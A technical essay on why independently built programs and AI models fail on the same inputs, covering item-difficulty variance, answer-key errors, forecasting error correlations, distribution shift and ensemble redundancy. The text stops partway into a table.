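Hard items make repeated samples from one model fail together, and they also make models that have nothing in common fail together. Engineers worked this out for ordinary software in the 1980s. To guard against programming mistakes, they had separate teams write programs to the same specification and took a majority vote among the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) examined how well this method performs if the teams work independently.

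Imagine everyone who might write such a program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program gives a wrong output on x. Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors, and it corresponds to item difficulty. Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither failure affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, one program fails at a rate equal to the mean of θ, and both fail at a rate equal to the mean of θ². The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

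joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The probability that two programs both fail on an input exceeds what it would be if they failed independently by the variance of difficulty across inputs. This variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult, so independently developed programs will almost never fail independently.

For example, suppose every model has a 2% error rate on half of the items and 38% on the other half, or 20% overall. If errors are independent within each half, two models both fail on 0.04% of the easy items and 14.4% of the hard ones. That averages 7.2%, compared with 4% if errors were independent across the whole benchmark. The difference equals the variance of the error rate across items, which is 0.18², or 0.0324, because each half lies 18 points from the mean. Dividing this by 0.2 × 0.8 gives a phi of 0.20.

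Phi is zero within both the easy half and the hard half. The correlation appears only when the halves are mixed, because an error by one model makes it more likely that the item is hard. If A misses an item, there is a 95% chance that the item is hard, so B's chance of missing it rises from 20% to 36.2%. Redundancy, B's chance of being right when A is wrong, therefore falls from 80% to 63.8%. With three such models, the majority is wrong on 16.2% of items, compared with 10.4% if their errors were independent across the whole benchmark.

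The effect can be much larger. If all models always missed the same fifth of the items and never missed the rest, the error rate would still be 20%, but phi would be 1. Difficulty alone can produce any phi from 0 to 1, and we can't tell from a measured value how much of it is due to difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem, because the chance of a shared failure varies from input to input.

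### Models built in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from a different development method. Each method then has its own difficulty for every input, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and both programs fail on x with probability θ₁(x)θ₂(x). Averaging again gives

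joint failure rate = e₁e₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two average error rates. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second method finds the first method's hard items easy and its easy items hard, with the same 2% and 38% error rates. Both models still err on 20% of items, but they fail together on only 0.76%. Phi is −0.20, and each model is right on 96.2% of the other's errors.

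This is the best case for these numbers. If both methods have the same spread of difficulty, the worst case is that exactly the same items are hard for both, which brings back Eckhardt and Lee's result. A second AI model from another company therefore helps to the extent that different inputs are hard for it, and coming from another company is only weak evidence of that. Testing can also reduce the benefit of using different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the theory to programs under repair and examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

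Littlewood and Miller also showed that programs and inputs are interchangeable in the theory. A randomly chosen program will fail on two random inputs more often than if the failures were independent, because some programs are worse than others, just as two programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, in Epoch AI's data, a model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others.

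### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways were using two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs' outputs differed. Knight and Leveson (1986) describe both systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and test the assumption behind them, that separately written programs fail independently. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor.

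Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program to avoid removing the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, but their individual failure rates imply about 126 such inputs if failures are independent. Knight and Leveson put the gap at about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

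A real pair of programs shows how low phi's maximum can be when models differ in accuracy. Program 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, and program 25, from Irvine, failed on 97. Program 3 failed on 94 of those 97, but phi is only 0.20, the same as in the two-group example above, because its maximum for this pair is 0.21.

Some of the programs shared mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this, another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This fault caused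 between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

The experiment rules out independent failures for these programs, but it doesn't separate hard inputs from shared misconceptions. Eckhardt and Lee's theory doesn't distinguish the two, since any input that triggers a common misconception counts as hard. The experiment also covered only one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the wider field in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001). They found clear evidence that several programs are more reliable than one, but they too considered the assumption of independent failures untenable.

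### Errors in the answer key

Knight and Leveson checked 27 programs against a reference program. If the reference alone had been wrong on some input, all 27 would have appeared to fail together. No more than eight ever did, so the reference was never the only program in error. Benchmarks often lack such evidence, and an item with a wrong answer key looks like one that every model fails.

If an item's answer key is wrong and no model gives the keyed answer, the item has a difficulty of 100% in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. Suppose the key is wrong in this way on a share w of the items, and two models err independently at rate e. The variance of the recorded difficulty is then w(1 − w)(1 − e)². The table shows the resulting phi when w is 2%. If the key were correct on every item, phi would be zero in every row.

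| True accuracy of each model | Recorded accuracy | Recorded phi |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.4% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 88.2% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 93.1% | 0.28 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 0.66 |

As models improve, the same few faulty items make up a growing share of their recorded errors. Part of any rise in error correlation among better models could therefore come from these items. A wrong answer key can also make two models look more different than they are. If the key contains a common mistake, a model that makes the mistake gets credit and a model that avoids it doesn't.

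*Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a paper on finding faulty benchmark questions, lists ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and bad grading as the main reasons a question may be invalid. Truong's summary gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the answer key has "4". Grading faults take the most work to find, since a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question and the key. As a result, benchmark makers seldom revise their tests after release.

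When a benchmark's errors are corrected, the usual check is whether the ranking of models changes, but this is weak evidence about correlations. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a backlist collection of statements by Epoch AI about its benchmark of difficult mathematics, reports that scores rose after the corrections while rankings stayed broadly similar. Stable rankings are reassuring for anyone choosing the best model, but they can hide an effect on correlations, because an item that every model fails due to a wrong answer key lowers all scores equally while adding to the correlation between every pair of models.

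In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 language models from 21 providers had all missed the same 17 of 330 questions on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with short written answers. This looked like a blind spot common to the whole industry. In September the study's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), withdrew the result and corrected the count to 0 of 330, because an audit had traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. In 16 of them the grader was at fault, for instance because it compared responses with a reference answer, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", that none of them could match. In the other case, an answer had been cut short.

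The correction raised the best model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.6% to 98.8%. The 17 questions account for only five of those 15 or so points, which suggests that the original grading also rejected right answers on questions where some other model got credit. A count of questions that every model missed doesn't include these grading errors, but they can still raise or lower the correlation between two models, depending on whether the models format their answers alike.

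By the formula above, 16 bad items out of 330 would give two independent models with 95% accuracy a phi of 0.48. The June paper also compared the number of questions that every model missed with the number predicted from pairwise correlations, and took the excess as a sign of a shared weakness. The project page now says that such an excess shows that a common cause exists, but that identifying it requires reading the questions.

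After the audit, Chen found no question that every model got wrong on the other mathematics tests, the competition programming problems or GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). The only one left was among 124 questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and raters who did not know how the models had answered judged it ambiguous. Because the pool has so many models, this result is little evidence of how often any two of them fail together. But it shows that reading the joint failures is worthwhile, and there are usually few enough to read. Such an audit should also include a sample of answers that the grader accepted, because reading only the failures can lower the count of joint failures but cannot raise it.

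### Outcomes that nobody could predict

Even a correct answer key can contain an element of chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions about real events. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus and were settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

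The trouble is that both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose every question is a fair coin toss, and two forecasters each give 0.5 plus some random noise of their own with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, so each error has a variance of 0.26. The covariance of the two errors is 0.25, since they have only the outcome in common, and

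correlation = 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96.

These forecasters share no information or habits of thought, but their errors are more highly correlated than those of any pair in Spiro's study. This is because the noise in the outcome, which affects all of their errors, is much larger than the errors the forecasters add.

Real questions are less random than coin tosses, so the effect on Spiro's figures is smaller. Its size can be roughly estimated from the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084 on these questions, and the variance of each model's errors was about 0.16. If 0.084 were the unavoidable part, the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if their other mistakes were independent. The true correlation from this source could be higher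 or lower, because the users made mistakes of their own and did not have the same information as the models. Shared mistakes or shared ignorance may well explain the difference between 0.5 and 0.77, the average of the three correlations.

Spiro says that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as those of human forecasters, for which he takes a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on crowds. This comparison doesn't show that the models are more alike than people are, because the human range can't describe errors on these questions by Spiro's definition. To check this, we can treat the crowd's forecast as the average of 20 unbiased people, the minimum number for a question in the study. Given the crowd's Brier score of 0.084, the formula for the variance of an average implies that a typical individual would score 0.25 if the correlation were 0.3, which is no better than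 saying 50% every time, and 0.58 if it were 0.1, which is far worse. Larger crowds would imply even worse individual scores. The calculation is approximate because Metaculus actually uses a median that favours recent forecasts.

Subtracting one model's forecast from another's is a better test of whether the models behave alike, because the outcome cancels out. Calculated from Spiro's correlations, Brier scores and average errors, the standard deviation of these differences is about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 points for each of the other two pairs, so the models often gave quite different forecasts. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is the best sign of a shared mistake, but the correlation leaves it out.

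The correlation of 0.77 is still the right number for some purposes, such as calculating how much averaging the three forecasts would help. Averaging would remove only about 15% of the variance of a single model's error, whether the common part of the error comes from the models or the world. But the correlation is not a measure of how similarly the models reason.

### How test makers choose the questions

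On multiple-choice tests, tempting wrong options raise the rate of matching errors, just as hard items raise the joint failure rate. If 70% of the models that miss a four-option question choose the same wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two, two wrong answers will match 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²), compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly.

In ordinary use, people seldom supply a list of tempting wrong answers. Chen asked the models the same GPQA questions with and without the options. On 54 questions that make sense without options, accuracy changed little, but the models missed different questions. A table of joint failures from the multiple-choice version may therefore not apply when the same models write their own answers. (The June version of the study had reported that every model missed ten of 79 questions in the free-response format, but most of those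 needed their options to be answerable. On the 54 remaining questions the corrected count is zero, or four if an answer counts as right only when all five AI judges accept it.)

A multiple-choice benchmark can make a particular mistake more tempting, but some mistakes are tempting even without answer options. Knight and Leveson's students had no options to choose from, and several of them still forgot the same case of the same geometry problem.

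Some test makers also keep only the questions that existing models got wrong, so that the test stays difficult for longer. In the two-group example, this would leave a test on which 95% of the items are hard. Two new models from the same population would each get 36.2% of the items wrong and would fail together on 13.7%, nearly twice the original 7.2%. But phi would fall from 0.20 to 0.03, because almost all the items would be equally difficult. Someone who looked only at phi would think the models had become nearly independent.

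The distortion is greater if the test makers filter with the same models whose correlation someone later measures. In the earlier example, models A and B both answered the same 855 of 1,000 items correctly, and phi was 0.5. If the test makers drop those 855 items, 145 remain, of which A alone misses 45, B alone misses 45, and both miss 55. Phi falls to −0.45, even though neither model's answers have changed, because every remaining item that A gets right is one that B gets wrong.

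Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 2% of the original keys are wrong, and the test makers keep only the questions that a model with 90% accuracy appears to miss. That model misses 10% of the sound questions and all of the faulty ones, so about 17% of the new test is faulty. Two later models that also miss every faulty question, but err independently on the sound ones with 95% accuracy, would show a phi of 0.76. Filtering can therefore push phi towards zero or well above it, depending on whether the remaining questions are mostly difficult or mostly faulty. A correlation from such a test is hard to interpret until someone has checked the keys.

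### Why shared difficulty still matters

A correlation that comes from item difficulty can still be harmful. In the two-group example, adjusting for difficulty leaves a residual dependence of zero, but the two models still fail together on 7.2% of items. A user whose inputs are like the benchmark will see that rate too, so planning for 4% would underestimate how often both fail. Knight and Leveson likewise point out that when two programs in operation fail on the same input, the reason doesn't matter.

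The adjustment helps predict how often models will fail together on new data. Errors in the benchmark's answer key don't affect how well the models do in use, so their contribution to the correlation should be removed. Chance in the outcomes will limit any forecasting system, whichever models it contains. Shared difficulty carries over in proportion to the number of hard inputs. If 80% of the new inputs are hard instead of half, each model will err on 30.8% of all new inputs and both will err on 11.6%. Applying the benchmark's overall phi of 0.20 to the new error rate would overestimate the joint error rate at 13.8%.

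This calculation requires knowing which inputs are hard. Item-response models can estimate difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, but when the answers come from AI models, the estimate also reflects errors those models learned from the same sources. Suppose nearly every model has learned the same outdated dose for a drug. Questions about the drug will look difficult, and the adjustment will attribute the shared errors to the questions, even though a hospital that used a second model to check the first would get the wrong dose from both.

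## How can a distribution shift change the correlation?

People often use a correlation measured on a benchmark to infer how an ensemble would do elsewhere. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), for example, tested five language models on 500 calculation problems, found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their right-or-wrong records, and inferred that an ensemble could be more robust than any single model. That may well be true for problems like those 500, but the correlation could be higher or lower on other problems, depending on how they differ. A shift can change the mix of easy and hard items, make a cue that the models share unreliable, take the models beyond their training data, or give them all the same faulty input.

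### A new mix of easy and hard items

In the two-group example from the previous section, two models each err on 2% of easy items and 38% of hard ones, independently within each group. Half of the benchmark items are hard, and phi is 0.20. Suppose that 90% of the new items are hard. Each model then errs on 34.4% of items, and both fail on

0.1 × 0.02² + 0.9 × 0.38² = 13.0%.

The variance of difficulty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.36², or 0.0117. Dividing it by 0.344 × 0.656 gives a phi of 0.05, a quarter of its old value, even though the joint failure rate has nearly doubled from 7.2%.

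As on the filtered test in the previous section, phi falls because almost all the items are now equally hard. The overlap expected by chance has risen from 4% to 11.8%, but phi doesn't include it.

| Share of hard items | Error rate of each model | Phi | Joint failure rate | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.06 | 0.2% | 92% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 0.25 | 2.9% | 68% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 7.2% | 64% |
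| 90% | 34.4% | 0.05 | 13.0% | 62% |

Phi is highest when about a fifth of the items are hard and drops towards zero as that share approaches 0% or 100%. Moving to easier data can therefore raise the correlation. If a benchmark consists mostly of hard questions and everyday use does not, phi might go from 0.05 to 0.25 while the joint failure rate drops from 13.0% to 2.9%, even though neither model behaves differently on any given kind of item. The first and last rows have almost the same phi, but their joint failure rates differ by a factor of about 70.

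### A shared cue that stops working

Models often rely on features that predict the right answer only in the data they learned from. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs built to study this problem, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. If two classifiers trained on it both rely on the background, both may misclassify a duck standing in a field.

Suppose two models each err on 5% of items where the cue holds and 90% of items where it fails, and that their errors are again independent within each group. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the items where the cue fails are very hard items, so the calculation is the same as before. However, the benchmark contains hardly any of them.

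| Items on which the cue fails | Error rate of each model | Phi | Joint failure rate | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (benchmark) | 5.2% | 0.03 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.72 | 41% | 14% |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 81% | 10% |

If the cue fails on half of the new items, two models whose errors looked almost independent both fail on 41% of all the new items. If the cue fails on every new item, both models fail on 81%, but phi returns to zero because all the items are equally hard.

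A benchmark of ordinary size would provide almost no evidence that the models share a cue. On 500 items, this pair would make about two joint errors on average, compared with about one if each model relied on a separate cue and the two cues failed equally often but independently. Two or more joint errors would occur 61% of the time with the shared cue and 39% with separate cues, so such a count is weak evidence either way. In 37% of such benchmarks, the shared cue would hold on all 500 items. The models' errors would then be independent throughout, and no statistic could reveal the shared cue.

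Separate cues can greatly reduce joint failures on the new data, depending on the shift. If only the first model's cue fails on half of the new items, both models fail on 2.5% of items. If both cues fail on half of the items, independently of each other, both models fail on 23%. If both cues fail on the same half, both models fail on 41%, the same as with a shared cue.

A misleading cue can also push models towards the same wrong answer, which makes agreement less useful as a check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this largely to attractive wrong options, which mislead any model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

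### Combining a model that uses the cue with one that avoids it

In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) analysed pairs of a standard model that relies on a cue and a robust model that does not. They assumed that, among items with the same right answer, the two models' outputs are independent on both the benchmark and the new data. They also assumed that both models are calibrated on the benchmark, so answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The ensemble adds the models' scores, so when the models disagree on a two-option question, it gives the more confident model's answer.

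They considered three things that can happen to the cue:

- **It may be missing.** A model that learned to recognize bears from black bears and sloth bears may rely on a shaggy mane, which polar bears lack. The standard model then has no preference among the answers.
- **It may be suppressed.** A model for satellite images may rely on features that are less common in another country. In the theory, both models' answers are then less reliable than their confidence implies, by the same factor on the scale of log-odds.
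- **It may be reversed.** In the test version of Waterbirds, landbirds appear against water and waterbirds against land, so the background points to the wrong answer.

For example, suppose the standard model is always 90% confident, while the robust model is 99% confident on half of the items and 70% on the rest. On the benchmark, the ensemble follows the robust model on the first half and the standard model on the second, so its accuracy is 94.5%, the average of 99% and 90%. The table's figures for the suppressed cue use half the log-odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

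| Cue | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the benchmark | 90% | 84.5% | 94.5% |
| Suppressed | 75% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| Missing | 50% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Reversed | 10% | 84.5% | 54.5% |

If the models do equally well on both answer options, phi is zero in every row, but the ensemble goes from 4.5 points above its better member to 30 points below it. So the gain from combining models may not carry over to new data even when the correlation does.

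Kumar and colleagues prove the general pattern for data in which every possible answer is equally common. If the cue is missing or suppressed, or if the new data are a mixture of the two, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model. If the cue is reversed, the ensemble's accuracy lies between theirs, because the standard model's score now counts as evidence for the wrong answer. The best rule would subtract that score instead of adding it, but nobody could learn this from the benchmark. In their experiments, which broadly agreed with the theory, the ensemble matched or beat both models on ten of eleven naturally occurring shifts and fell between them on three datasets with reversed cues.

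The theory assumes that the models' outputs are independent, so it doesn't cover two models that share a cue. An ensemble of two such models has no robust member. The benefit in the experiments came from choosing a second model that differed from the first in a known and relevant way, and a low phi on the benchmark would not have identified that model.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A shift can also reduce the correlation. Training constrains a model's answers fairly tightly where there are examples and much less where there are none. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with small artificial datasets that have gaps between groups of points. Two classifiers can agree on every training point but disagree everywhere in the gaps.

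Suppose two models give the same answer to every two-option question on a benchmark and are right on 95% of them. The correlation between their errors, phi, is 1, so the second model looks redundant. In use, 40% of the questions are of a kind the benchmark doesn't cover, and on these the models always give opposite answers and each is right half of the time. Each model's error rate rises from 5% to 23%, but they fail together only on the familiar questions, so the joint failure rate falls from 5% to 3% and phi falls to −0.13. If the models instead gave the same answers on the new questions, and were still right half of the time, their benchmark results would be identical, but they would fail together on 23% of questions in use and phi would stay at 1.

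Models don't necessarily diverge just because they could. Ross and colleagues trained sets of neural networks that differed only in their random starting points, using the half of each dataset closest to its centre, and tested them on the half farther away. On all five datasets, the average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.9 or higher. This was not a test of the same networks on two kinds of data, because the researchers trained new ones for it. But it does show that networks trained in the usual way can make nearly the same mistakes far from their training data. (Ross and colleagues also developed a training method that encourages networks to diverge there.)

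Language models may diverge more, because they differ in more than their starting points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that some models may answer an unusual question incorrectly, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The paper also notes that language models can repeat factual errors from their training text. Models trained on the same text could therefore share those errors, even if unfamiliar questions affect them differently.

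In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) analyze theoretically when combining models trained by the same procedure will help. They split the expected squared error into a bias, which all the models share, and a variance, which comes from differences between training runs. Averaging can reduce only the variance. New inputs increase the variance because the training data constrain the models' predictions on them less. A change in the relation between input and answer increases the bias.

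For example, suppose ten models each have a variance of 1 and no bias, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. On new data, each model's expected squared error rises to 5. If the whole increase is variance and the correlation stays the same, the error of the average is 5 × (0.2 + 0.8/10), or 1.4. If the increase comes from the same constant bias of 2 in every model, which adds 2² to the squared error, the error of the average is 4 + 0.28, or 4.28. Averaging removes 72% of a single model's error with the added variance and 14% with the bias, although the correlation is 0.2 in both cases.

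The link between new inputs and variance rests on simplifying assumptions about very wide networks. Ramé and colleagues also average the networks' internal parameters, which only approximates averaging their predictions. Still, their account fits their results on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the answer during training but this relation is reversed in the test. Averaging did not solve the problem because the models had learned the same misleading relation.

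### One faulty input for every model

Models can also fail together because an input they share is faulty. Suppose two models answer questions about company policy using the same document. Each errs on 5% of questions when the document is correct and on 80% when it contains a relevant mistake. In each case, the two models' errors are independent. On a benchmark where every document is correct, phi is zero and both models fail on 0.25% of questions. If one question in ten involves a faulty document in use, each model errs on 12.5% of questions, both fail on 6.6%, and phi rises to 0.46.

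If each model instead used its own source, and the two sources contained mistakes equally often but independently, phi would be zero and the joint failure rate would be 1.6%. The correlation in the first case comes entirely from the shared document. Replacing the second model with one from another company wouldn't help if the new model trusted the document just as much. But if the new model recognized the mistakes, and its error rate stayed at 5% on faulty documents, the pair would fail together on only 0.6% of questions.

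*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* borrows the term "response diversity" from ecology to describe variation in how components that do the same job respond to a disturbance. The paper argues that redundancy protects a system only if it has such variation. For language models, it recommends comparing complete configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and earlier interactions. Two different models with the same faulty instructions may offer little protection against each other's errors. The paper's experiments compared models without tools or other additions, so they don't show how much shared components matter in practice.

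### The parallel with financial crises

Investors buy shares in several countries so that gains in one market can offset losses in another. But correlations between markets tend to rise in crises, which reduces this protection when investors most need it. Economists have debated whether crises create new links between markets or only make existing links more visible.

Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed that correlations can rise even if the links stay the same. Suppose the return in market B is a fixed multiple of the return in market A plus some independent movement of its own. If A becomes more volatile and nothing else changes, A accounts for a larger share of B's movements. With ρ as the correlation in calm times and δ as the proportional increase in A's variance,

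correlation in the crisis = ρ × √((1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²)).

If the correlation is 0.5 in calm times and A's variance becomes four times as large (δ = 3), the correlation rises to 0.76.

Forbes and Rigobon applied this correction to the month after the Hong Kong stock market began to crash in October 1997. Before the correction, the average correlation between Hong Kong and 27 other markets rose from 0.20 before the crash to 0.53 during that month. After the correction, it rose from 0.22 to 0.32, and the number of markets with a statistically significant increase fell from fifteen to one.

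Higher variance is probably not the whole explanation, though. The correction assumes that no unobserved shock hits both markets and that B doesn't affect A. In *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia questioned how such tests treat shocks specific to Hong Kong and found evidence of new or stronger links for at least five of 17 countries.

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, give another example of how misleading the comparison can be. They simulated two markets with a constant correlation of 0.50 and split the results by the size of one market's movements. The correlation was 0.21 in the half with small movements and 0.62 in the half with large ones. But in monthly data on the five largest stock markets from 1958 to 1996, they found that correlations rose in falling markets and not in rising ones, a difference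 that volatility alone would not produce.

For AI models, the counterpart of market A's variance is the variance of item difficulty. When the shared cue goes from failing on 0.2% of items to failing on half, this variance rises from 0.0014 to 0.18, and phi rises with it, although each model behaves as before on each kind of item. When the share of hard items goes from 50% to 90%, the variance falls and so does phi. A change in phi is therefore not enough to show that the models themselves have become more or less alike. (The correction from finance doesn't apply directly to phi, because the variance of a right-or-wrong record depends on the error rate.)

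### Which changes a benchmark can reveal in advance

Researchers can use a benchmark to estimate the effect of a new difficulty mix fairly well if it contains enough easy and hard items to measure the joint failure rate on each, and if they can tell which new items are hard. Weighting the two rates by the new mix then gives the 13.0% calculated above, without running the models on the new data.

The same method works for a shared cue if someone suspects the cue and collects items on which it fails. With 500 such items, a test would clearly show that the models fail together on about 81% of them. Finding 500 by random sampling would take about 250,000 items, because the cue fails on only 0.2% of the benchmark distribution. A targeted test is far more practical, but it can only examine cues that someone has thought of.

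A benchmark that supplies only correct documents won't show how models respond to a fault in a document they share. Engineers can test this by inserting mistakes into the documents and running the complete system with the instructions and sources the models will have in use. The result may not hold for other kinds of mistakes.

No one can run such a test for inputs unlike anything in the benchmark until they obtain examples. The benchmark results in the gap example are equally consistent with joint failure rates of 3% and 23%, and a larger sample of the same kind of benchmark items would not narrow that range.

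## What have experiments with image classifiers found?

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same few test sets for years, so some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting those particular pictures. To find out, Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures for collecting ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten categories) and tested existing models on the new images. Mania and Sra recount in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Yet the new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones.

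Later experiments covered many more kinds of new data and measured agreement between pairs of models as well as the accuracy of each model. They mostly report those two quantities rather than error correlations, so working out what they imply for joint failures takes some arithmetic.

### Accuracy on a line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They tested each model on held-out images from its training distribution and on images from a new distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

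Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line for many shifts. R², the share of the variation the line explains, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set. It was 0.984 for 162 models on fMoW, a set of satellite images in which the new ones come from later years. Longer training, more training data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the line.

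Some shifts had no such line. In Camelyon17, models classify images of tissue samples by whether they contain a tumour, and the new images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which the shift moves all images in a random direction. If images have very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so the shift gives no model an advantage. The line disappears if someone who knows the models chooses the direction. A shift that happens to change a cue the models share would also violate the assumption of a random direction, because its direction would be related to what the models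 learned.

The theory also requires the spread of the data to keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, but only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, so even a mathematically simple shift can disrupt the linear relationship.

### Agreement on the same line

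A year later, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, applied the same analysis to agreement between pairs of networks, testing hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. Agreement followed a line on the same shifts as accuracy, and on those shifts the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

| New data | Categories | Slope for accuracy | R² for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for agreement |
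|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| fMoW | 62 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (a remake of CIFAR-10) | 10 | 0.77 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras) | 182 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

For ImageNetV2, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. A network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.674, so its predicted probit value on ImageNetV2 is 0.946 × 0.674 − 0.309 = 0.33, or an accuracy of 63%.

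The match between the two lines is specific to neural networks. Older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours often had an agreement line too, but with a different slope or intercept. Even among neural networks, the match isn't always exact. On CIFAR-10.2, the difference between the slopes was statistically significant. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal.

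Agreement can be measured without labels, so one can fit the agreement line on unlabelled new images and use it to predict accuracy. The predictions were off by about 2 points on average for ImageNetV2 and by about 5 for Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

An R² above 0.99 for agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem that similar pairs stay similar on new data. The networks range from weak to strong, and agreement rises with accuracy, so accuracy alone could account for much of the fit. On a task with two categories and a phi of 0.5, for example, two models with 60% accuracy agree on 76% of items, and two models with 90% accuracy agree on 91%. For the second pair, raising phi from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise agreement only from 89.2% to 92.8%. New data could therefore change which pairs have highly correlated errors without weakening the linear fit much.

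### From agreement to joint failures

With two categories, models that are both wrong always agree, so rearranging the relation that Kim uses between error rates and disagreement gives

joint failure rate = (agreement + 1 − accuracy₁ − accuracy₂) / 2.

Suppose two networks each have 90% accuracy on a two-category benchmark and agree on 90% of its items. On new data, each has 70% accuracy. If agreement follows the same line as accuracy, it also falls to 70%, because that line maps 90% on the benchmark to 70% on the new data. The table compares this with a case where agreement stays at 90%.

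| | Accuracy | Agreement | Joint failure rate | Phi | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
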